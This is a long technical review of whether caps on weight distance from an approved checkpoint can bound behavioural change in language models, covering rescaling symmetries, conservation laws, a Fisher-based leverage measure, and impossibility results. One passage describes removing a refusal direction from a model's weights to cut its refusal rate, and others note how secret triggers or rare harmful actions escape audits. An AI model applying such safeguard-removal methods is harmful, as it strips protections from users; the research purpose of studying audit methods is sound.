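The worst-case divergence over a set of prompts ignores symmetries just as the average does, and the rare phrase would give it a value of 10 nats instead of 0.00001. It is hard to compute, though. Testing more prompts, or searching for bad ones, gives only a lower limit, since an untested prompt might be worse. An upper limit requires a proof about the whole set, such as the path metric theorem, and for large networks that limit was far too loose to be useful.

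### What an average over tokens hides

Averaging over the tokens in an answer can also hide important changes. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured the change using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is always finite. On answers to competition mathematics problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of token positions for one version and more than 83 percent for the other.

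The few positions that did change accounted for most of the improvement. The original model solved about 8 percent of the problems, and the version that had changed less solved about 25 percent. When the original model wrote the answers but the trained model chose about 4 percent of the tokens, at positions where the two disagreed most, accuracy rose to the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, letting the original model choose about 5 percent of the tokens, fewer than 30 per answer, brought the trained model's accuracy back down to 8 percent. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable.

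Averaging divergence over tokens gives a decision about whether to refuse the same weight as a punctuation mark. Suppose a test contains one such decision for every 500 tokens. If an update cuts the probability of refusing from 99 to 1 percent, the divergence at that token is 4.5 nats, which adds only 0.009 nats to the average. A slight change in style that adds 0.01 nats at every token would raise the average more.

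KL is also insensitive to rare actions that become more common. If an update raises the probability of a harmful command from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence is about 0.001 nats with the old model first and 0.006 with the new model first. An agent that faces this choice a million times would issue the command about 1,000 times instead of once. To catch this change, evaluators have to choose the action in advance and compare its probability under the two models.

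## The case for keeping raw distance from fixed starting weights

Raw parameter distance doesn't depend on inputs, while output tests cover only the inputs that testers choose. If no weights change, the model behaves as before on every prompt, including a secret trigger phrase that no tester would guess. A cap on distance is an attempt to extend that assurance to small changes.

A cap is also cheap to enforce. After each training step, the engineers compare the new weights with the approved ones, and if the distance exceeds $r$, they pull the weights back to the edge of the ball:

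$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + r\,\frac{\theta - \theta_0}{\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2}.$$

This takes a few operations per weight. An auditor can check the result later from the two weight files alone.

Defenders of raw distance accept that rescaling can change it arbitrarily, but reply that rescaling happens only if someone does it. The hospital's update starts from one known checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and reaches its final weights by training. If a compression tool later rotates the model, the engineers can measure the distance before it does. The distances that Zhu and colleagues measured between related models suggest that training doesn't reorder units either.

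### Why gradients don't point along the orbit

The defense has some mathematics behind it. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$ (including its bias) and outgoing weights $a$. Rescaling by $s = e^t$ leaves the loss unchanged, so $L(e^t w, e^{-t} a)$ is the same for every $t$. Differentiating at $t = 0$ gives

$$w \cdot \nabla_w L - a \cdot \nabla_a L = 0.$$

The left side is the dot product of the gradient with $(w, -a)$, the direction in which rescaling moves the weights. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the orbit. In the two-weight network, for example, the gradient is $(w_1w_2 - 1)(w_2, w_1)$ and the orbit direction is $(w_1, -w_2)$, so their dot product is zero.

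*Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) gives the same proof for any smooth family of symmetries and checks it on attention, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged. In a small attention model, the share of the gradient along these rotations was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 along random directions.

### A quantity that training conserves

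Gradient flow is an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move at a velocity of $-\nabla L$. Along such a path,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2\right) = -2\left(w \cdot \nabla_w L - a \cdot \nabla_a L\right) = 0.$$

The difference between the squared norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights therefore never changes. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for every hidden unit in a deep ReLU network. Summing over a layer's units shows that the difference between the squared norms of consecutive layers also stays constant, which helps explain why networks that start with small weights end up with layers of similar size. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that the known laws of this kind are the only independent ones that hold for every dataset.

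In a network with one hidden layer, the conserved difference $\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2$ is enough to rule out rescaling. Multiplying $w$ by $s$ and dividing $a$ by $s$ changes the difference to $s^2\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2/s^2$, which increases with $s$, so only one point on each rescaling orbit matches the starting value. Suppose the two-weight network starts at $(1, 0.9)$ and trains toward a slope of 1. The conserved difference is 0.19, and the only solution with positive weights and that difference is $(1.049, 0.954)$, which is 0.072 from the starting point. Gradient flow from that starting point can't reach the equivalent solution $(1000, 0.001)$.

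Attention is less constrained. Without rotary encoding, gradient flow conserves the matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$, which limits how far the queries can grow at the expense of the keys, but no such law limits rotations. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) note in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* that, of the matrices that generate these symmetries, only the symmetric ones yield a conserved quantity, which excludes those that generate rotations. A long run can therefore build up a net rotation even though the weights never move in a rotation direction at any instant, much as a car that can't slide sideways can still end up in the parking space beside it.

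### Finite steps, Adam and weight decay

Real training takes finite steps. With learning rate $\eta$, the first-order terms still cancel, and one step of gradient descent changes the conserved difference by

$$\eta^2\left(\|\nabla_w L\|^2 - \|\nabla_a L\|^2\right).$$

From $(1, 0.9)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, this is −0.000019, which is negligible next to 0.19. From the unbalanced copy $(1000, 0.0009)$, it is −100.

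Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that the expected drift under stochastic gradient descent is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates, as long as the gradients stay bounded. When they trained a ResNet-18 for 50 steps at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, the drift grew with the square of the learning rate, as predicted. The drift scaled the same way in a transformer trained on film reviews. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a lower exponent of roughly 1.16 for total drift.

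Large learning rates can even strengthen the case for raw distance, because they keep training from settling at very unbalanced weights. Gradient descent often reaches a regime called the edge of stability, in which the top curvature of the loss settles near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analyze the smoothed path through these oscillations and find that, in the two-weight network, the oscillations push the weights toward equal size, although training can settle before they get there. A stable solution also needs a top curvature of at most $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, that means $w_1^2 + w_2^2 \le 20$, so neither weight can exceed about 4.5, and training could not settle at $(1000, 0.001)$.

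Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, violates the conservation law more severely. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the step no longer follows the gradient. In a simplified version, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, and the sign of its gradient determines the direction. At $(2, 0.1)$, with a target slope of 1, both weights rise by $\eta$, and the step's component along the orbit is 67 percent of the step's length.

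Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for quantities that this simplified Adam conserves. They found none for attention or for two-layer linear networks, except that $|w_1| - |w_2|$ stays constant when each layer of the linear network has one weight. The conservation law for LoRA adapters in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It holds with random batches and a common form of gradient clipping, but it doesn't cover Adam or momentum.

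Weight decay moves the weights along the orbit too. Adding $-\lambda\theta$ to the velocity gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2\right) = -2\lambda\left(\|w\|^2 - \|a\|^2\right),$$

so the imbalance shrinks exponentially, a result that *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) also derives. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) combines weight decay, momentum, noise and finite steps in one framework and derives exact equations for 12,751 combinations of weights in an image classifier.

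These effects are too small to produce an extreme rescaling during a short update. Over 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the simplified Adam can move each weight by at most 0.01, and weight decay shrinks the imbalance by 0.2 percent. The defense is therefore reasonably sound for short updates, even though the exact theorem doesn't apply to the way people train language models.

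### Stating the metric

A change of coordinates needs a different answer, and Kristiadi and colleagues supply it. Their remedy of converting the metric along with the coordinates has a simple matrix form. Let $G$ be the matrix that defines squared length as $v^\top G v$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones, a small step $v$ becomes $Jv$ and the metric becomes $J^{-\top} G J^{-1}$. The length then stays the same:

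$$(Jv)^\top \left(J^{-\top} G J^{-1}\right)(Jv) = v^\top G v.$$

For an ordinary L2 cap, $G$ is the identity matrix. The cap is well defined once the rule specifies L2 length in the coordinates of the approved file.

The same conversion handles shared rescaling, which we can treat as a linear change of coordinates for both models, but it doesn't help with separate rescaling. When $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1000, 0.001)$, the identity metric becomes a diagonal matrix with entries $10^{-6}$ and $10^6$. Under this metric, subtracting 0.001 from the second weight is an update of length 1, the same as the equivalent update to the original network, so a cap of 0.001 would block it.

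Kristiadi and colleagues apply the same argument to training. Gradient descent normally takes a different path after a change of coordinates, but only because the software drops the metric. Converting the metric along with the coordinates restores the original path, exactly for gradient flow and less accurately as the steps get larger. On this account, any metric is invariant to coordinates if we convert it properly, not just the Fisher matrix, which researchers often prefer for that reason.

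Every positive-definite matrix passes the consistency test, including those that ignore how the weights affect the network's behavior, so a regulator needs some other justification for choosing a particular metric.

### Distance relative to each layer

Bernstein and colleagues offer such a justification for the per-layer ratio $\|\Delta W_l\|_F/\|W_l\|_F$. For a network with $L$ layers, they prove that on every nonzero input

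$$\frac{\|f_{\theta'}(x) - f_\theta(x)\|_2}{\|f_\theta(x)\|_2} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\kappa^2\right)^L\left[\prod_{l=1}^L\left(1 + \frac{\|\Delta W_l\|_F}{\|W_l\|_F}\right) - 1\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit how much the activation function can shrink or stretch its input. $\kappa$ limits the ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, which measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. This limit must hold for the old weights, the new weights and the changes between them.

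In the best case, with $\alpha = \beta$ and $\kappa = 1$, changing each of 32 layers by 1 percent changes the output by at most 37 percent. Raising $\kappa$ to 2 makes that limit about $10^{19}$ times larger. The theorem excludes ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and so has no positive $\alpha$. A LoRA adapter's change has many singular values of zero, which makes $\kappa$ infinite.

The ratio has worked better as a guide to training. Bernstein and colleagues assume that the gradient changes no faster than the bracketed term, with no constant in front. Under that assumption, a step along the negative gradient lowers the loss if it changes each layer by less than $2^{1/L} - 1$ of its size, or 4.4 percent for 16 layers. Their optimizer, Fromage, fixes the relative size of each layer's step and worked well on image generators and language transformers without learning-rate tuning.

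Even with the theorem, the ratio is still invariant to shared rescaling of whole layers, but not to separate rescaling or to shared rescaling of individual units. Rescaling individual units also affects $\kappa$. If a layer is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 1,000 raises $\kappa$ from 1 to 1,000. Keeping the starting weights fixed prevents anyone from rescaling them later, but the ratio still depends on whatever unit scales the approved checkpoint has.

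### Equal outputs, different futures

A measure that ignores rescaling treats two equivalent copies as the same model, even though they can respond differently to further training.

Networks with the same path products $\Phi$ can learn at different speeds. Gradient flow changes $\Phi$ at a rate of $-P\,\nabla_\Phi L$, where $P = \partial\Phi\,\partial\Phi^\top$ depends on how the weights divide up each product. In the two-weight network, $P = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about a million at $(1000, 0.001)$, although the product is 1 at both. If both networks are trained on the same new target, the slope of the second initially changes 500,000 times as fast.

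In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) use this to speed up training. Before the first training step, they rescale the network without changing its function, to bring $P$ as close as they can to a multiple of the identity matrix. On CIFAR-10, rescaled fully connected networks reached 99 percent training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. A convolutional network reached 80 percent test accuracy, up from 77 percent without rescaling. The gains were smaller in deeper networks and at higher learning rates.

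Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, had to remove this effect before measuring another one. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a simple game. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same number of rewards regardless of its answers. Exposure to the game might have changed the scales of the hidden units' weights differently in the two copies. Before both copies learned a new task, Schulz therefore set each hidden unit's up-projection weights to length 1 and adjusted the down-projection to compensate.

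The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers still learned faster. Their average gain in expected reward was 4.02 percentage points larger. In a second experiment, where both copies trained on identical answers, the gain in the probability of a correct response was 8.67 points larger. On two of the four targets in the first experiment, the faster learners started out behind, so ranking the copies by their current answers would have picked the wrong one. An approximation built from each copy's starting answers and Jacobian (the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights) predicted the advantage. Giving both copies the same Jacobian almost eliminated the predicted advantage. So the weights contained information about future learning that the answers lacked, but Schulz extracted it from derivatives, not from a distance.

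#### An adapter that breaks later

The best evidence for distance itself comes from Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*. Sheikh trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The "drilled" model trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the "once-trained" model on 4,480 solutions once each. A third model revisited the drilled model's problems but trained on a new solution each time. All three then trained for one epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. These are their scores on held-out problems, in percent:

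| Model | Before the extra epoch | After, same adapter | After, adapter merged and a new one trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 96.2 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| New solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | not tested |

Weight change indicated that the drilled model was fragile, while accuracy before the extra epoch did not. Among 18 versions of the 9B model, every version drilled for about eight passes had adapted weights that moved by 2.0 to 2.8 percent of their norm, and these versions lost 12 to 62 points in a harsher test of later training. In the other versions, the weights moved by at most 1.2 percent, and the loss was at most 1.7 points. Sheikh then predicted that the weights of a model drilled for five passes would move by about 1.4 percent. They moved by 1.35 percent, and the model lost 9.5 points more than the once-trained model, which put it between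 the two groups.

In one case, weight change even did better than a measure of outputs. Sheikh recorded how much less likely the base model's solutions became under each trained model. This measure flagged the drilled models, but it also nearly flagged a robust model trained on unusually predictable solutions. That model's weights had moved only 0.61 percent.

But the number of passes separated the fragile models from the others just as well, and among the drilled models, weight change didn't predict the size of the loss. Sheikh chose this analysis after seeing the results, except for the five-pass prediction.

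The last column of the table is harder for defenders of raw distance to explain. Merging an adapter into the base weights preserves the function up to rounding and gives exactly the weight matrices that the unmerged model uses. The raw distance between the merged and unmerged matrices is therefore zero, yet the drilled model lost 9.4 points when training continued on the old adapter and none when it started on a new one.

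Sheikh's explanation depends on the adapter's two factors, whose product $UV$ is added to a weight matrix. A small training step changes that product by about $U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$. Drilling had roughly doubled the norm of $U$, from 14.2 to 27.8, so later steps moved the drilled model's weights 1.6 to 2.4 times as far. A new adapter removes this difference because it starts equally small in every model. Sheikh does not claim to have proven this explanation, and it is incomplete, because in a harsher test the drilled model lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one even with a new adapter. A distance meant to warn about future training would have to include at least the separate factors.

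### What a fixed start leaves open

Fixing the starting weights removes many false alarms, because ordinary training tends to move little along the orbit. It does not help with the more dangerous error, a short update that changes behavior a great deal. If anything, the same mathematics makes that error more likely, because the step along the negative gradient lowers the training loss more than any other step of the same small L2 length, and none of its length goes into rescaling.

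The cap also allows every update inside the ball, whether or not gradient descent would find it. The move from $(1, 0.9)$ to a slope of 1 covered a distance of 0.072. Suppose the approved checkpoint is the equivalent $(1000, 0.0009)$, and the engineers keep it fixed. A cap of 0.072 then lets the second weight rise to 0.0729 or fall to −0.0711, so the slope can be anywhere from about −71 to 73. Real checkpoints are probably much better balanced than this, but a regulator can't tell from the radius alone whether the approved one is. Even from the same kind of checkpoint, the same distance can produce very different amounts of behavioral change, as the contrast between pretraining and DPO in Shiromani's measurements suggests.

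## How much behavior changes per unit of weight change

Even if nobody rescales the weights, distance from a known checkpoint is a useful measure of behavioral change only if moving a given distance changes behavior by about the same amount each time.

Shiromani measured this rate in openly released language models and found that it differed between kinds of training by a factor of almost 30,000.

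### Defining leverage

Shiromani's measure, leverage, compares an update with random weight changes of the same size. An update $\Delta$ changes the score that the model gives to each possible next token. Let $J_t\Delta$ be the rate at which those scores change, at position $t$ in some text, as the weights start to move along $\Delta$. Let $p_t$ be the starting model's next-token probabilities. After a small fraction $\alpha$ of the update, the KL divergence from the starting model at that position is about

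$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta).$$

The formula uses a variance because raising every score equally does not change the probabilities. For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely and the full update would raise the first one's score by 1. The variance is 0.25, so a tenth of the update gives a divergence of 0.00125 nats, which matches the exact value.

The average of this variance over all positions is the Fisher quadratic form, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$. Shiromani halves it and divides by the squared relative displacement:

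$$c(\Delta) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2/\|\theta_0\|^2}.$$

Leverage is $c(\Delta)$ divided by the average $c$ of random changes to the same starting weights. If the random changes are equally likely to point in any direction, this works out to

$$\mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{iso}} = \frac{\Delta^\top F\Delta\,/\,\|\Delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,F\,/\,d},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. A leverage of 1 means that the update affects outputs no more than a random change of the same length. At a leverage of 100, it produces 100 times the KL divergence.

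In the two-weight network at $(1, 1)$, a step that raises both weights by the same amount has a leverage of 2, and a step that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount has a leverage of 0. Leverage cannot exceed the number of weights, so it is at most 2 in this network but could be enormous in a language model.

### Results for released models

Shiromani measured 16 updates from the Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B model families on about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The reinforcement learning stages mostly rewarded answers that a program could check. The last column uses a second kind of random change, explained below.

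| Training stage | Relative displacement | Leverage against random directions | Leverage against random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining windows | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 | 264–533 |
| DPO | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

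Leverage can differ greatly between updates made with the same kind of training. Zephyr's DPO update moved the weights 1.7 times as far as Tülu-3's but had one-sixtieth the leverage. Leverage also depends on the text used to measure it. One Olmo-3 update, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, had a leverage of 4,356 on worked math problems and 235 on Wikipedia articles.

High leverage doesn't necessarily mean a large total change, because leverage is a rate per unit of squared distance. Olmo-3's DPO stage for its Instruct model had a leverage of 6,165, but the pretraining windows moved the weights more than 400 times as far. If random weight changes of the same size had the same effect at both starting points, the quadratic formula would give the pretraining windows 20 to 30 times the KL divergence of the DPO stage.

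However, that formula is unreliable over such long distances. Shiromani moved the weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model, in a straight line from one pretraining checkpoint to another. The model's behavior diverged from that of the starting checkpoint by 2.66 nats after 30 percent of the distance, but by only 0.40 nats at the end.

### Whether leverage depends on the coordinates

Leverage depends on how the weights are scaled, even though it is a ratio. A shared rescaling that multiplies each weight by its own factor $t_i$ leaves $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ unchanged but changes $\|\Delta\|^2$ and $\mathrm{tr}\,F$, the two quantities that $\mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{iso}}$ divides by.

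Shiromani's second comparison keeps the size of each weight's change and randomizes only its sign. The cross terms in the quadratic form then average to zero, leaving $\sum_i F_{ii}\Delta_i^2$. The rescaling turns $\Delta_i$ into $t_i\Delta_i$ and $F_{ii}$ into $F_{ii}/t_i^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{sign}} = \frac{\Delta^\top F\Delta}{\sum_i F_{ii}\,\Delta_i^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta^\top F\Delta}{\sum_i (F_{ii}/t_i^2)\,(t_i\Delta_i)^2} = \mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{sign}}.$$

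For example, raising both weights of the two-weight network by 1 percent changes the function in the same way at $(1, 1)$ and $(1000, 0.001)$. The sign version gives 2 at both points, but the version with random directions gives 2 at the first and about $8 \times 10^{-12}$ at the second.

A shared rotation, by contrast, can change $\mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{sign}}$ but leaves $\mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{iso}}$ unchanged, because rotations preserve lengths and the trace. So neither version is invariant under all the symmetries of a transformer. But both are near 1 for pretraining, about 3 to 6 for supervised fine-tuning, and in the hundreds or thousands for the other stages, so the differences are unlikely to be an artifact of scaling.

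The sign version also has a practical use. In a method called DARE, engineers compress an update by keeping each weight's change with probability $p$, dividing the kept changes by $p$ and dropping the rest. Shiromani derived the damage this should do, as a fraction of the KL divergence that the whole update caused:

$$\frac{1 - p}{p\,\mathrm{Lev}_{\mathrm{sign}}}.$$

A reinforcement learning update to OLMo-2-1B with a sign leverage of 474 was compressed by keeping 1 percent of its changes. The predicted damage was 21 percent, and the measured damage was 22 percent. The expected squared distance between the compressed and fine-tuned models is $(1 - p)/p = 99$ times the squared length of the update, where $p = 0.01$ is the fraction of changes kept. The compressed model is therefore about ten times as far from the fine-tuned model as the original model is, yet its outputs are much closer to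 the fine-tuned model's than the original's are.

### Distance and behavior in other experiments

Several other experiments, using different methods, also find that distance is a poor guide to behavior.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a network forgets during fine-tuning. They trained a small network to recognize digits and items of clothing, fine-tuned it on a digit task in many ways, and then tested it on the clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the digit task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on weight change explained 34 percent when the change was measured by the sum of absolute changes, and 58 percent when it was measured by the spectral norm or weighted by the Fisher matrix. In language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent, but the paper gives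 no comparable figures for weight change.

#### Choosing which weights to train

A more direct test is to vary which weights change while keeping the size of the update similar. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) did this with LoRA adapters in *Not How Many, But Which*. They froze one of an adapter's two matrices and trained only a small share of the entries in the other, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. They picked the entries at random or by the size of their gradients on 50 examples.

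With 10,000 trainable entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 9.5 to 64.2 percent when Sehanobish and Lovering picked the entries by gradient. With random entries it reached only 9.8 percent. They also compared outputs on 100 competition problems for five models trained on such problems. The adapters had changed by similar amounts, but the KL divergence from the original model was 19 to 74 times as large with one of the gradient-based selections as with random entries:

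| Model | Entries picked by gradient | Random entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.283 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.240 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.074 | 0.001 |

The selected entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as the random ones, so the changes weren't exactly matched in size. If divergence grows with squared distance, this difference accounts for at most a factor of about 4 in divergence.

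The explanation is how the training steps add up. Under GRPO, the gradients at different steps were almost perpendicular, so most weights moved back and forth and only a few moved steadily in one direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradients pointed in similar directions throughout, and random entries did nearly as well as selected ones on most tasks.

#### Behavior that returns while the weights stay put

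In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) identified the direction $d$ in a model's activations associated with refusing harmful requests. To suppress refusals, they removed this direction from the weights by replacing each relevant matrix $W$ with $W - dd^\top W$. Across five models, this cut the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset, in which about 0.1 percent of the answers were refusals, then raised it to 61 percent.

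The edit stayed in place. Glass and colleagues measured the fraction of the weights' original strength along $d$ that had returned, and the mean was 0.004 over 20 runs. These runs also included a second edit, which shortened answers, and a second kind of training. The recovery in the weights did not correlate significantly with the recovery in behavior.

Their results also limit how much the raw distance could have fallen. Let $E$ be the edit and $U$ the later change to the same matrices. The squared distance from the original weights is

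$$\|E + U\|^2 = \|E\|^2 + 2\langle U, E\rangle + \|U\|^2,$$

where $\langle U, E\rangle$ is the dot product of the two changes. Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79 percent of the edit, which means that $-\langle U, E\rangle$ was at most $0.0079\,\|E\|^2$. The distance from the original weights therefore fell by at most 0.8 percent, and it rose in any run where $U$ was longer than about an eighth of $E$. An auditor who relied on distance would conclude that the model was still about as far from the original as before, even though much of its refusal behavior had returned.

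#### Half of an update

Different behaviors can change at different rates even along a single update. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines MedGemma-4B, a medical version of the general model Gemma-3-4B. Adding the full change in the text-processing weights to Gemma reproduced 97 percent of MedGemma's gain on medical exam questions, and adding half of the change, which is half the distance, reproduced 86 percent. But on the non-medical question sets where MedGemma did worse than Gemma, half of the change caused only about a quarter of the drop in performance.

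A second pair of models gave similar figures. Half of the weight change from Qwen2.5-7B to the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B produced 87 percent of the medical gain and about a fifth of the losses. The full change produced 118 percent of the gain, though with wide error margins.

The size of the change in each part of the network was no better a guide to where the medical gain came from. In the second pair, the MLP layers contained 88 percent of the squared change, and in both pairs MLP changes reproduced more of the gain than attention changes did. But random selections of weights with a matching amount of change sometimes reproduced as much of the gain or more, so *Beyond Endpoint Gains* doesn't attribute the gain to any one type of layer.

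### One training recipe at a time

Even without a general conversion rate between weight change and behavioral change, distance could still be useful within one training recipe (the same starting weights, data, loss and optimizer settings). If the rate is stable there, engineers could measure it once and then use distance to monitor later runs.

Leverage comes closest to constant in reinforcement learning. It stayed between 480 and 620 across 13 released checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B's reinforcement learning stage, covering steps 200 to 2,600. In Shiromani's own short GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stayed between 200 and 320. When leverage is constant, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance.

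In supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO, leverage fell as the weights moved. On the same small model, it fell roughly as the distance to the power −1.0 to −1.4 for supervised fine-tuning and −0.4 to −0.8 for DPO. If leverage falls as $r^{-s}$ at distance $r$, the estimated divergence grows as $r^{2-s}$. For $s = 1.3$, doubling the distance multiplies the estimated divergence by 1.6, compared with 4 if leverage were constant. A rate measured early in a run would therefore overestimate the later change. Engineers could use a curve instead of a single rate. Some evidence supports this, since 10,000-step runs matched 600-step runs to within about 1 percent where their distances overlapped.

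#### Why long pretraining resembles a random change

The amount of behavior change per unit of weight change isn't stable during pretraining either. Shiromani measured windows of Olmo-3's pretraining that all ended at the same checkpoint. On ordinary prose, the leverage was 4 to 15 for a window of 814 steps and about 1 for windows of 30,000 steps or more.

A simple model of training noise explains most of this decline. Near a minimum, the randomness in SGD pushes the weights hardest along steep directions, but the slope also pulls them back hardest there. If the noise has covariance $F/B$ for batch size $B$, and the learning rate is $\eta$, the long-run covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights satisfies

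$$F\Sigma + \Sigma F = \frac{\eta}{B}F,$$

and the solution is $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}I$. The weights therefore spread equally in all directions, as a random change would, and leverage approaches 1. Steep directions reach this state first, so short windows have higher leverage. The model doesn't explain why some long windows still had a leverage as high as 25 on mathematics.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) found a similar slowdown late in the pretraining of Pythia models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, taking ten times as many steps multiplied the squared weight distance by about 8 but the KL divergence by only 1.6. Kishino and colleagues suggest that this happens because hidden units can be reordered without changing the output. But ordinary training doesn't seem to reorder units,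 so the noise model is a more likely explanation. In that model, steep directions stop contributing new changes in output while the weights keep drifting along flat ones.

Even for a single pair of checkpoints, the rate can depend on which checkpoint it is measured at. Shiromani found that the leverage of Pythia-1.4B's update between steps 100,000 and 143,000 was 3.5 to 5.6 times as high at the later checkpoint as at the earlier one.

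#### Repeating a recipe and changing it

The best evidence for a stable rate comes from a repeated DPO run. Shiromani started from the released OLMo-2-1B checkpoint and followed the published recipe twice, with the data in different orders:

| Run | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.0852% | 1,452 |
| First repeat | 0.0859% | 1,447 |
| Second repeat | 0.0855% | 1,504 |

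The leverage fell from about 3,300 to about 1,500 during each repeat, but it followed nearly the same curve both times. This is good evidence that a fixed training recipe gives a repeatable relationship between distance and outputs. The evidence comes from one DPO stage of one small model, and both repeats used the same data.

The relationship did not hold when the recipe changed. An ordinary DPO recipe starting from the same checkpoint had one-sixth to one-fifth of the leverage at the same distance. The published recipe uses a version of the loss that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Replacing this with the standard loss lowered the leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3, while replacing the data lowered it by a factor of 1.8. With the published loss and data and a constant learning rate, reducing the batch size from 128 to 8 lowered the leverage by a factor of about 4.

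The number format used in training also affects leverage. Many training programs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and if that is less than half the gap to the next number the format can store, rounding cancels the change. At a learning rate of 0.000005, about 90 percent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights never moved. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training avoids this. At equal distances, updates trained without that copy had 1.8 to 7.3 times lower leverage.

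Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same models in bf16 and in a 32-bit format. Performance was identical, but the bf16 runs left many weights unchanged and the 32-bit runs did not. Anyone who calibrates distance against behavior would therefore have to recalibrate after changing the loss, the batch size or the number format.

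## What a limit on parameter distance certifies

The leverage measurements describe updates that someone trained. A cap on weight changes also allows models that no training run has produced. A regulator who accepts a cap in place of new tests therefore needs a certificate, a proof that every model the cap allows meets the requirement.

### No radius is safe for every copy of a network

If a ReLU network has a unit in its last hidden layer that is active on some input, then for any radius $r > 0$ and any output change $D$, there are weights that compute the same function as the network and from which a move of length $r$ changes some output by more than $D$.

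To prove this, let the unit have incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $a$, and let $x^*$ be an input that activates it, so that $h = w \cdot x^* + b$ is positive. Rescale the unit by a factor $s$. The network still computes the same function, but the unit now passes $sh$ to the output layer instead of $h$. Then add $r$ to the weight from this unit to output $k$. On the input $x^*$, that output changes by

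$$\left(\frac{a_k}{s} + r\right)sh - \frac{a_k}{s}\,sh = r\,s\,h,$$

and any $s$ larger than $D/(rh)$ makes this more than $D$. Only one weight has moved, so the move has length $r$ in both the L2 norm and the maximum norm.

The condition about an active unit excludes almost no networks, because a network with every unit in its last hidden layer off on every input could only return its output biases.

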